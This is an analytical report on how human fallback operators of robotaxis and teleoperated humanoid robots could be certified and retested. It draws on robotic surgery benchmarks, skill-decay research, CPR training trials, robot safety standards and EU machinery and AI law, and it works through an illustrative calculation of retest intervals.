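An individual licence is best suited to preventing the kind of wrong judgement made in Austin. A test with unannounced school buses would identify agents who don't know what a stop arm means or don't look carefully.

It would be less effective against occasional lapses. An agent who misreads 2 per cent of school bus scenes still has about a 36 per cent chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.98 to the power of 50). For questions with serious consequences, a company could require two agents to agree before the car moves. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases, but a poor picture could mislead them both.

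A slow response can have several causes, and a licence would address only some of them. According to SFMTA, San Francisco dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes to Waymo's hotline in June 2025, six months before the blackout, without getting an effective response. A timed practical test could have revealed if the people answering did not know how to get a car moved, but it would not have prevented the delay if there were too few of them or if they had to wait for someone else to act.

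Licensing individual agents would do almost nothing about overload. A company can detect that risk in advance only by testing the whole team and its software under a heavy load. But it might help to test the manager who decides when to take cars off the road. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. A manager who had rehearsed a citywide power cut might have acted sooner, although staff would still have had to answer requests from the cars already stopped at junctions.

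## Controlling robot arms at a distance: tests for surgeons and rules for humanoid robots

Robotaxi staff mostly answer questions, but a robot with arms may need a person to control its hands to free a jammed drawer or pick up a dropped box. Surgeons have worked through robots since the 1990s, and their training includes well-developed tests of this skill. A surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and the robot's instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements.

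Surgeons are only partly comparable to fallback operators. They control the robot throughout an operation, so unlike fallback operators they stay in practice through ordinary work. They also know in advance which operation they will perform, and they seldom have to work over a slow connection.

### Practising until the score is good enough

Proficiency-based training replaces a fixed number of hours or cases with a target score. Trainers record experts' times and errors on a task and use them to set the target. Trainees practise until they reach it, then take a test on a more realistic task to show that the skill carries over.

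Suppose experts using the robot tie a knot in 90 seconds with one error on average. A trainee who takes 80 seconds but makes four errors has to keep practising, and so does one who makes no errors but takes three minutes. One person may need five attempts and another 50, but both finish at the same level. Airlines in the Advanced Qualification Program similarly let pilots finish training when they meet the standard.

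In *Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum*, Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues set benchmarks for a basic course that 66 experts had helped to design. Thirty experienced robotic surgeons repeated seven tasks on three training devices until they stopped improving. The researchers averaged the scores for each task, removed outliers and used the new average as the benchmark. They set the pass mark for the written test in much the same way. The experts averaged 39.4 correct answers out of 44, so trainees needed 39.

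The average expert score is a demanding target, because roughly half the experts may fall short of it on a given attempt. It also reflects what experts usually do, which may differ from what is safe. If a few extra seconds do not affect the patient, a strict time limit may only make trainees hurry.

### What the trial found

The researchers tested the course at 12 teaching centres between April 2015 and November 2016. They randomly assigned 123 surgeons and trainees, most of whom had little robotic experience, to four groups. Three groups trained to the benchmarks, one on a physical model called the Dome and the other two each on a different virtual-reality simulator. The control group took their own centres' robotic training, which at 11 of the 12 centres used all or part of the robot manufacturer's curriculum.

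Before and after training, participants performed five tasks, such as suturing and cutting, on bird tissue with a real surgical robot. Pairs of raters scored videos of the tasks without knowing who was operating or whether a video was recorded before or after training.

Of the 123 participants, 99 finished. After training, all four groups were 32 to 40 per cent faster and made 47 to 55 per cent fewer errors, but they did not differ significantly from one another in time (P = 0.55) or errors (P = 0.59). Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only when the P value is below 0.05.

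Satava and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the course produced better performance, based on a further analysis of 84 participants that adjusted for differences between the groups. In that analysis, residents (trainee surgeons) and fellows (surgeons in specialist training) who had used the Dome made fewer errors than controls. Fellows who had used the Dome or one of the simulators were also faster.

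Adjusting made sense because ten fully qualified surgeons finished in the control group, compared with three or four in each of the others, and they had started out better than the residents. But the subgroups were tiny, with only four fellows finishing in the Dome group and two in the control group.

The dropout rate was also higher in the benchmark groups (21 of 91 people, or 23 per cent) than in the control group (3 of 32, or 9 per cent). If people who struggled to reach the benchmarks were more likely to leave, the results make the course look better than it was.

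The trial is therefore weak evidence that expert benchmarks work better than other serious training. It doesn't show that the benchmarks are useless either, because the controls also took robotic courses. The researchers did not record how much training each control received, so the benchmarks may have shortened or lengthened training. They also did not test anyone during real surgery.

The trial's results on scoring are more useful to a robot company. When raters used a checklist of specific errors, their agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. When they used a scale of general robotic skill, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, even though they had practised scoring together. A company could have raters record whether an operator dropped a cup or touched a bystander, instead of rating how smoothly the operator worked from one to five.

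One of the simulators also had faulty software, which forced trainees to repeat some tasks and may have made its scores unreliable. The group that used it improved least. A company that suspends operators for failing a simulator check would need to be sure the simulator was working.

### Six weeks without practice

The trial tested people when they had finished training, so it can't show how long their skill lasted. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Der and colleagues in which sixteen urologists (seven trainees and nine experts) performed needle exercises on a robotic simulator before and after a six-week break from practice. After the break, they were slower and less accurate, and their instruments collided more often. The trainees lost more accuracy than the experts.

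The surgeons also felt that their skills had declined. That is encouraging, because the plant operators Bainbridge described might not notice their own decline. But the study was small, and a simulator score doesn't show whether a patient would have been harmed.

Some of the lost skill may return after a short warm-up. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, speed recovered on an immediate second attempt, but error and quality scores did not fully recover. A surgeon can warm up before an operation, but a fallback operator may have to rescue a robot within minutes, after weeks without a request. A check for fallback operators should therefore score the first attempt.

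Regular practice may not protect every skill equally. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 11 surgical residents trained to proficiency and then did regular virtual practice for eight weeks. The residents maintained their needle driving skill but took more than 20 per cent longer on two other exercises.

### How hospitals grant and renew permission

A surgeon needs both a medical licence and the hospital's permission, known as privileges, to use its robot. Hospitals often set their own conditions for granting privileges. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* lists the usual ones. The surgeon must already have permission to perform the same operation without a robot, and must have performed at least 20 open or keyhole operations in the past 12 months with acceptable results and complication rates.

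New robotic surgeons then usually operate under a proctor, an experienced colleague who observes and assesses them. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five proctored cases before independent practice, then 20 to 24 procedures a year to remain authorized, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. There is no universal, mandatory standard. The main US manufacturer has trained surgeons but has had no legal authority to require certification before it sells a hospital the robot.

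Twenty-four procedures a year averages about one every two weeks, but an annual total, like the quarterly shift minimum for reactor operators, does not require even spacing. If a hospital counted by calendar year, a surgeon could perform the required number of operations for 2026 in January and those for 2027 in December, meeting the minimum in both years despite 22 months away from the robot.

The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) found that no caseload or interval between cases has been defined for staying in practice. It reports that many hospitals use the number of proctored cases as a proxy for proficiency.

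### Whether case counts measure competence

Hospitals can easily check case counts, which reflect work on real patients, including decisions that a needle exercise leaves out. A surgeon who has performed no robotic operations this year is a concern, even with a high simulator score.

It is hard to decide how many procedures a surgeon should have to complete. *Recommendations for a standardised educational program in robot assisted gynaecological surgery*, a European consensus, cites studies that put proficiency at anywhere from 10 to 100 procedures. It concludes that certification should rest mainly on an assessment of competence. Yet the experts who reached this consensus also agreed that a training centre should handle more than 100 cases a year, though they admitted that they lacked hard data for this.

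Previous training also changes how many cases a surgeon needs. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites a consensus that experience with keyhole surgery, simulation and supervision can shorten the learning curve from over 150 cases to as few as 12 to 15 for selected procedures. A minimum of 50 cases would then be too low for some surgeons and higher than others need.

*The Learning Curve in Robotic HPB Surgery*, a review of liver, pancreas and bile duct surgery, goes further and argues that surgeons with equal case numbers differ markedly in skill and complication rates, so the count fails to separate good surgeons from weak ones. This is a strong objection to relying on counts alone. However, Appel, Sacher and colleagues (2026) note in *ROBECS one* that the alternative, standard proficiency-based courses, remains underdeveloped for robotic general surgery.

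Neither side has much evidence from patients. According to the European colorectal guideline, no data link the process of granting permission to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. An expert panel it cites recommends combining the number of procedures a surgeon performs each year with complication rates, repeat operations and readmissions, and reviewing videos of procedures. That seems sensible, because the number of procedures shows only whether a surgeon had the chance to practise, and reviewers can see from the videos how well they worked.

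Surgeons also have no settled interval for retesting. *Correction: Procedural robotic surgery training* reports a UK consensus study of trainee surgeons in which 80.5 per cent agreed that robotic credentials should include reassessment, and 87.7 per cent favoured repeating it every five years. These figures show what trainees find acceptable, not how long the skill lasts, and the urologists in Der's study had lost some accuracy after six weeks.

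Case counts would be even less informative for a robot's fallback operator, because an operator might log 500 sessions guiding a robot around chairs without ever controlling a robot that was carrying boiling water.

### Operators of humanoid robots

Makers of humanoid robots employ teleoperators to help with tasks the robot can't do alone and to record movements that its software can learn from. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered customers sessions in which a company expert would guide the robot through an unfamiliar chore.

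In 2024, Tesla advertised for people between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall to do recording work for its Optimus humanoid. Applicants had to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day while carrying up to 30 pounds, and to wear a motion-capture suit and headset for long periods. Height and stamina matter for that job, but they are poor evidence that a person could take over a robot and get it out of trouble in a stranger's kitchen.

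Recording work could still help fallback operators stay in practice. Someone who spends three days a week picking up cups and folding towels through a robot gets far more manual practice than someone who waits for faults. But this practice would cover only planned tasks, so the company would still need operators to rehearse unplanned ones.

Surgery's method would suit the manual part of the job quite well. A warehouse company could time its ten best operators as they free a jammed crate. If they averaged 45 seconds without touching the shelving, new operators could practise until they matched that, then attempt a different crate on a real shelf. If the company fitted new hands to the robot, it would have to test its best operators again, because they set the old benchmark with different hands.

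The crate exercise would not test how well operators understand a scene they have just joined. A surgeon sees the operation from the start, but a teleoperator may take over a robot that already has its arm inside a cupboard and a child somewhere behind it. An examiner could test this by starting the exercise halfway through a task and asking the operator to say what is near the robot before moving anything.

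### When stopping is not safe

A robotaxi that has braked to a halt stays where it is, as does a wheeled delivery robot on level ground. But Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* notes that humanoids and four-legged robots stay upright only because their motors keep correcting their balance. If someone cuts the power, a humanoid may fall, and a hand that needs power to grip may drop what it is holding.

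A remote operator is unlikely to react fast enough to prevent a fall. A rigid pole 1.7 metres long, toppling from a 5-degree lean, hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds. A robot whose knees gave way could collapse sooner. If the operator takes a second to notice and respond, and the connection adds 0.15 seconds, the command arrives when the robot is almost on the ground. The software therefore has to keep the robot balanced, and the operator's job is to choose the right way to stop.

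Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to a controlled halt before cutting power. A humanoid could also stop walking but keep its motors on to stay upright. Each choice carries a risk. A standing robot with live motors can still move unexpectedly. Putting down a load and crouching before cutting power takes several seconds and requires working software.

Suppose a humanoid is carrying a 15 kg box along an aisle when a worker trips and falls at its feet. Cutting the power could drop the robot and the box onto the worker, so the operator should make the robot stand still or step back. If instead the robot's arm is swinging wildly at someone a few metres from where the robot would land, cutting the power may be right even though the robot will fall. An operator who has only learned to cut the power would do so in both cases. A proficiency check would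 need to include both, in an order the operator can't predict.

### What the robot standards cover

International standards address parts of this problem. Companies generally adopt them voluntarily, so the standards have publication dates but no binding effective dates.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised edition published in February 2025 |
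| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal, professional and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots | New edition in final approval in June 2026, to replace the 2014 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft under review in June 2026 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). But neither of the two established standards, ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, fully covers a humanoid in a factory. BSI explained when a new standard was proposed that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites.

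The draft standard for balancing robots from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers robots that could become unstable without power, but its scope has two gaps that matter for teleoperation. It excludes homes and other non-industrial places, where ISO's service-robot standard may apply instead. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A humanoid that a remote operator steers all day would therefore fall outside the draft, but one that walks by itself and occasionally needs an operator's help would probably fall within it.

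All three standards mainly address robot safety, and none includes a benchmark for the teleoperator's skill like the one in surgery. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather criticised existing standards for overlooking dynamic stability and interaction with untrained users. A planned second part of the balancing-robot standard will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications, and would be a natural place for operator requirements.

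### The supervisor in EU machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It creates a role for the "supervisor" of autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. A machine that needs a supervisory function must not run unless that function is active.

The supervisor does not have to watch the machine constantly. It must alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require them to intervene, and must give them a "complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning. They may then only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. The machine must carry out its own safety functions while it carries out their commands.

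If a humanoid got stuck with a crate half off a shelf, a supervisor could order it to move to a safe position, but taking over its arms to push the crate back would require a separate remote-control mode. The regulation calls a person responsible for a machine's movement a "driver", even when they guide it from a distance. One fallback operator might therefore switch between supervisor and driver within a minute, and would need training for both roles.

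In remote-control mode, the machine must automatically and immediately stop operating if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This rule is sensible for a tracked digger, but a humanoid on a staircase would have to stop its task while continuing to balance. The regulation allows this, because it also requires the machine to prevent potentially dangerous operation and does not define stopping as cutting the power.

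These rules govern how manufacturers build the machine. The provisions on supervisors and drivers set no test, minimum practice or retraining interval. Separate EU workplace law requires employers to adequately train workers who use work equipment, but it sets no proficiency score for teleoperators.

### The AI Act's requirement for competent overseers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a personal standard. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. AI that performs safety functions in machinery can count as high-risk, so this duty might have covered many robot operators.

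*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, changed that. It postponed the main high-risk duties for uses that the Act lists separately, such as some uses in employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the products to which those duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

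The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on designing systems for human oversight, among others. But the list of provisions to carry over, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, does not include Article 26. A manufacturer may therefore have to build a robot that a competent person can oversee, while the AI Act no longer requires the company using the robot to provide that person. The Commission could try to fill the gap, but the annex it must amend covers the design and construction of machines, so a duty to train staff would fit awkwardly there.

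The AI Act's general duty on staff knowledge is also weaker. Since late July 2026, companies have had to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The duty does not apply directly to the high-risk AI in machinery that the amendment moved. Where it does apply, a robot company could meet it with a short online course, which would not show whether an operator could get a humanoid safely down from a ladder.

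## How often to retest: evidence on forgetting and a worked calculation

Airline captains return to the simulator every six months, reactor operators take an operating test every year, and the proposed US drone rules would require staff to repeat their training every two years. None of these rules comes with measurements of how quickly people forget the skills. Researchers have measured forgetting in many other tasks, and their results suggest that even six months without practice is too long for some skills. The right interval depends on the task and on how often the operator performs it at work.

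### What the reviews of forgetting found

Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. To compare studies that use different scores, they divide the change in score by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An average person who lost one standard deviation would score below about five-sixths of a newly trained group.

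In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) collected 189 results, removed 11 outliers and averaged the rest, which covered 8,719 people.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
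| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The article's abstract gives a loss of 1.4 after more than a year, while its detailed results give 1.27, and only three results support either figure. The losses also don't rise steadily with time. People seem to have lost more after two weeks than after two months, which is unlikely for any one skill, so the studies with short gaps probably used different tasks from the studies with long ones.

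Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, tested this by repeating the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for movement skills. The loss in accuracy within a week shrank from 1.01 to 0.13. Tatel suggests that some of the early losses in the 1998 review came from artificial tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables.

A later and larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), analysed 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, about 13 months when measured by speed, and about 11 months when measured by scores that mixed the two. Tatel's earlier dissertation, which used nearly the same data, estimates how much of the gain remains at each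 point.

| Months of little or no use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 | None | 12% | 16% |

On these averages, a person who trained for an emergency in January and never practised the response would lose about four-fifths of the gain in accuracy by the next January. A yearly test might detect the loss, but only after the person had spent months on duty with reduced accuracy.

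These estimates are much weaker for long gaps than for short ones. Of the 493 gaps that Tatel examined, 44 per cent were shorter than a week and only 29 gaps were longer than six months. Gap length also accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation between studies in how much accuracy people lost. A regulator could therefore use the curve as a starting point, but not to predict the loss of a particular skill.

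The true losses may be larger. In 378 of the dissertation's results, people did better after the break than before it. Many of those breaks lasted a week or less, so the second test probably gave people more practice before they had forgotten much. Other improvements may reflect tests with several attempts, in which people relearned the skill and their average score was better than their first try.

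### Which skills fade fastest

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 review, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical tasks. This fits the experiment by Casner and colleagues, in which airline pilots still flew reasonably well by hand but lost track of where they were. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also linked greater mental demands with greater loss.

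The 2025 review covers only skills that involve movement, so its curve fits a remote driver better than a remote assistant, whose skill may well fade sooner.

The evidence is mixed on whether people forget fixed procedures, such as a checklist, faster than open-ended tasks, such as tracking a target. Arthur and colleagues expected that they would, but found the opposite. Most of the open-ended tasks in their data were also mental, which could explain the result. Tatel found that people forgot fixed procedures faster when measured by mixed scores, but found no difference in accuracy.

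Both reviews found that people retained realistic tasks better than artificial ones, though the difference was tiny in the 1998 review. Tatel also found signs that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks took more effort to learn. Both findings are mildly encouraging for robot companies, since rescuing a stuck humanoid is realistic and complex.

Speed is a poor guide to whether someone still gets the answer right. In studies that reported both speed and accuracy, changes in the two were only weakly correlated (0.16). A company that tracks how quickly its assistants answer could see steady times while their answers got worse.

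More initial training might slow forgetting. Based on earlier reviews, Arthur and colleagues say that practice beyond the point of first success is apparently the most important influence on retention. They found only a small effect in their own data, but just 30 of their results included information about such practice. Occasional practice has better support. In Tatel's analysis, people who had a few chances to perform the task during the gap lost accuracy about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly.

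### A trial of four practice schedules

Many people train in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) but seldom perform it, and when they do they must get it right at once, much like fallback operators in a rare emergency. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

The most direct comparison of retraining intervals is a randomised trial, *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019), which assigned people to practise on a manikin every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. In each session they performed CPR for two minutes, with visual feedback and coaching, and repeated it until they reached an "excellent" standard or had made three attempts. That standard required at least 90 per cent of compressions to have the right depth and rate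 and a full release of the chest.

After a year, the researchers tested all 167 participants.

| Practice interval | Share who performed excellent CPR at one year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice did significantly better than each of the other schedules. The difference between 6 and 12 months was small, only two or three people if the groups were equal in size. For a regulator deciding how often to require this training, the choice between 6 and 12 months is the least important one in the range.

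The monthly group also practised far more in total, so the trial compares whole schedules and does not isolate the effect of forgetting. The standard was also strict, and someone who narrowly missed it might still have helped a patient. But more than two-fifths of the people who practised every month missed it, so a company should be cautious about assuming that yearly practice will maintain a demanding skill.

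Monthly practice can be short. Three two-minute attempts a month add up to 72 minutes a year, not counting coaching and setup. A robot operator could rehearse one difficult scene at the start of a shift in about six minutes.

Other researchers have tried to fit the interval to the person. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues gave nursing students refreshers every three months, every six months, or whenever software predicted that the individual needed one. Students on the six-month schedule did worse on some measures. Personal schedules are attractive for remote staff because a company already has records of what each person has handled.

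Even for CPR, nobody has established the best training intervals, according to *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020), a study of 475 nursing students.

### How remote drivers and robot operators learn

Recent studies of remote operators show how quickly people learn the work. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) found that interventions by a safety driver in the vehicle fell sharply over a remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) puts the critical learning phase at the first 200 km.

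A person whose brief takeovers add up to one hour a year, at an average of 30 km/h, would take more than 13 years to reach 400 km, so they would need to do most of their learning in training.

Humanoid operators also improve quickly at first. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), pairs of operators used a humanoid robot to repeat a flip-over task. Their median time fell from 81 seconds in the first block of attempts to 39 seconds in the fourth, within one session. Five of the eight failed attempts came in the first block. The study did not show that the operators had stopped improving by the fourth block, so a company that set its benchmark after one session might make it too easy.

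None of these studies retested its operators after a break, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so for remote driving or robot teleoperation. The experiment would not be hard to design. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft's attitude steady, divided them into three matched groups, and retested one group after six months without practice. A robot company could do the same with newly trained operators, using gaps of one, three and six months.

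### An illustrative calculation

Until such results exist, a company can at least calculate what its assumptions imply. The numbers below are illustrative and were not measured in any fleet.

Suppose each operator meets one type of emergency 0.2 times a month on average, or about once every five months, and that the emergencies arrive at random. The chance of meeting none in *t* months is then e to the power of −0.2*t*. For three months:

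e^(−0.2 × 3) = e^(−0.6) ≈ 55%

More than half the operators would therefore have no cases in a given three-month period. About 30 per cent would have none in six months, and 9 per cent would have none in a year.

The calculation also depends on how quickly operators forget. Suppose their skill fades at the rate Tatel estimates for accuracy, and they can handle the emergency safely as long as they keep at least two-thirds of what they gained in training. They would reach that limit after about three months. Suppose also that either a check or a real case gives them enough practice to restore the skill fully.

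An operator is then below the limit only if more than three months have passed since the last check and no real case has come up in the past three months. With a yearly check, 9 of the 12 months come more than three months after it, so the share of time that an operator spends below the limit is:

0.55 × 9/12 ≈ 41%

Because emergencies arrive at random, about 41 per cent of them would also reach an operator who was below the limit. Checking every six months would reduce that to 27 per cent (0.55 × 3/6), and checking every three months would reduce it to zero. To keep it under 5 per cent, the company would have to check operators about every 3.3 months.

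The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0% | 27% | 41% | 48% |
| Emergencies ten times rarer | 0% | 47% | 71% | 82% |
| One emergency a month | 0% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Operators reach the limit after six months | 0% | 0% | 15% | 23% |
| Operators reach the limit after one month | 55% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
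| Real cases do not restore the skill | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

*Share of emergencies that reach an operator who is below the limit, by interval between checks.*

Ordinary work keeps most operators in practice for an emergency that comes up every month, so a yearly check leaves little risk, but skill at handling a rare emergency depends almost entirely on the check. A single retest interval for the whole job would therefore be too long for some types of request or shorter than necessary for others.

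The assumption that real cases count as practice may not hold when operators get no feedback. An operator who handles a blocked staircase badly and never hears about it may have practised the mistake. A company has better grounds for counting rare cases as practice if it reviews each one with the operator.

A company with 100 operators would see about 240 of these emergencies a year. On the original assumptions, yearly checks would take 100 sessions and leave about 99 of the emergencies to operators below the limit. Checks every six months would take 200 sessions and leave about 66, and checks every three months would take 400 sessions and leave none. Each extra session therefore prevents about a third of a case until the interval reaches three months, after which more frequent checks would prevent no more. Whether the extra sessions are worthwhile depends on how serious the emergency is,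 for example whether the robot would drop a parcel or fall on someone.

People forget gradually and at different rates, so operators don't suddenly become unsafe after three months. The two-thirds limit is invented, but a company could replace it with one based on evidence from a test like the airlines' First Look, by comparing operators' results with the time since they last practised the scenario.

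### What a pass can prove

The calculation so far has assumed that an operator who passes a check is competent, but a short test cannot establish that very precisely. Suppose an operator faces 20 independent scenarios and handles all of them correctly. Someone who fails 14 per cent of such scenarios would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

At 95 per cent confidence, an operator with a perfect score could therefore still fail in up to about 14 per cent of emergencies, or roughly one in seven. The true failure rate may be far lower, but this test cannot establish that.

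Shorter tests show even less. Without other evidence, an operator who passed all five scenarios, the minimum number of individual tasks in a reactor operator's test, could still have a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would require 59 passes in a row. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require 299, or about 15 hours of testing at three minutes per scenario.

No company will test every operator for 15 hours in one session on one type of emergency, but a company could spread the scenarios over the year. Five unannounced scenarios a month make 60 a year, and an operator who got them all right would have a limit of about 5 per cent. The scenarios would also give operators regular practice, which a single long test each year would not.

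This works only if the scenes are independent. Twenty views of the same school bus from slightly different angles are closer to one scene than to 20. An operator's skill must also stay roughly constant over the year for the company to add up the results, and operators must not learn the scenes from one another.

Combining all the operators' results doesn't solve the problem for individuals. If 100 operators each passed 20 scenarios, the company could be confident that their average failure rate was below about 0.15 per cent. It would be much less certain about any one operator's failure rate, which matters because a single operator will handle the next emergency.

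### Why hours on duty can mislead

Counting hours on duty may cost less than retesting, but it doesn't show whether operators are in practice at handling a rare emergency. Suppose an operator works 1,800 hours a year, meets the emergency 0.2 times a month on average and spends five minutes on each case. That gives 2.4 cases and 12 minutes of practice a year. The rest of the hours may keep the operator familiar with the screen and the procedures, but they include no practice at this emergency.

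Operators with identical hours can also have very different experience. Among 100 people with this workload, chance alone would leave about nine with no cases in a year and give about ten five or more. All 100 would meet a requirement of 1,000 hours a year. A record of when each operator last handled or rehearsed each type of emergency would show which nine needed practice.

Emergencies also often cluster, so the calculation is too optimistic in assuming they arrive at random. No one handles a stopped school bus during the summer holidays or an icy ramp in July, so a whole team can be out of practice at once. A company can schedule the school bus scenes for the last week of the holidays, whatever the date on each person's certificate.

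## Which requirements carry over to robots

None of the systems described so far would suit robot operators as it stands, but most have at least one part worth copying.

| Who | Certified for | Examiner | Recent practice | Retest | Simulator | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline captain | One aircraft type | FAA inspector or approved check pilot | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days | Check every 12 months, with another check or a simulator course every 6 | Usual for checks | No flying until they pass |
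| US reactor operator (Part 55) | Named controls at one plant | NRC at first, then the company | 7 or 5 shifts a quarter, depending on length | Operating test yearly | Copy of the plant's control room | Off duty until retrained and retested |
| US drone pilot (Part 107) | Small drones | Test centre at first, then nobody | None | Online course every 24 months | None | No certificate |
| US flight coordinator (proposed Part 108) | One drone model | Company | Some experience in 12 months | Training every 24 months, no standard test | None required | Largely up to the company |
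| German technical supervisor | One manufacturer's vehicle | Manufacturer | None | None | None required | No retest to fail |
| German supervisor's helper | The same | Manufacturer | None | Practical test yearly | Simulated breakdowns | Not spelled out |
| German remote driver | One keeper's vehicles | Keeper | None | "Regular" checks | Optional | No remote driving |
| California remote driver or assistant | Each type of task or request | Company | None | None | None required | No work of that type |
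| Robotic surgeon | Robotic operations at one hospital | Hospital, often through a proctor | Often 20 to 24 operations a year | No settled interval | Varies | Hospital decides |

Airlines and nuclear plants repeatedly test people on emergencies, and an outside authority approves the examiners or inspects the tests. The newer rules for remote staff mostly control who may start the job. They require a driving licence, a clean record or an engineering qualification, and largely leave it to the company to keep the person competent.

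An industry's age doesn't fully explain whether it retests its operators. German helpers take a practical test every year, although their role has existed only since 2022, while robotic surgery is decades old and still has no agreed retest. The size of the worst accident may explain more, since a crashed airliner or a melted reactor core affects far more people than one surgeon's mistake. Most robots can't do that much damage either, so copying the whole airline or nuclear system would be excessive. It makes more sense to judge each feature separately.

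### Six features that could transfer

Task-specific certification carries over to robots best. California already applies it to remote staff but doesn't define where one type of request ends and the next begins. A workable rule would be to split a type in two whenever people who do well on one part often do badly on the other. Suppose 40 remote assistants each judge 20 scenes with plastic bags and 20 with school buses. One certificate is enough if the assistants who misjudge buses are mostly those who misjudge bags, but the company needs two if the scores are mostly unrelated.

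When certificates are narrow, a robot may have to wait for the one person allowed to help it, so everyone on shift should be able to make any robot safe in the meantime. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* similarly requires both remote drivers and remote assistants to be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there.

Robot companies should find it easier than older industries to measure recency by counting actual interventions. Reactor operators renewing their licences report roughly how many hours they have operated the plant, according to eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, but a robot company's software can log what happened in every session. German companies that want a permit to test autonomous vehicles must already arrange to supply data on how many alternative manoeuvres people approved and when, according to the text on Gesetze im Internet.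 Those data must not identify anyone, so the authority can't use them to find out who is short of practice, but the company could keep the same log with operators' names.

A count alone would still be misleading, because an operator who approved 12 dangerous movements in a row would be up to date. The log should count only reviewed cases, over a rolling period.

Unannounced scenarios are much easier to arrange for remote staff than for pilots, because remote staff see the robot's surroundings on a screen. In airport security, software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A robot company could similarly put a recording of a school bus into a remote assistant's queue, without sending the answer to any vehicle.

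The company would have to hold back test scenes whenever real robots were waiting, so the scenes would mostly test operators in quiet periods. That is useful because attention fades when little happens, but it leaves operators untested when they are busy. The method also works less well for direct control. An operator steering a robot's arms would probably notice the switch to a simulation, so the company would need a real robot in a mock kitchen, which would also avoid using pictures of customers' homes.

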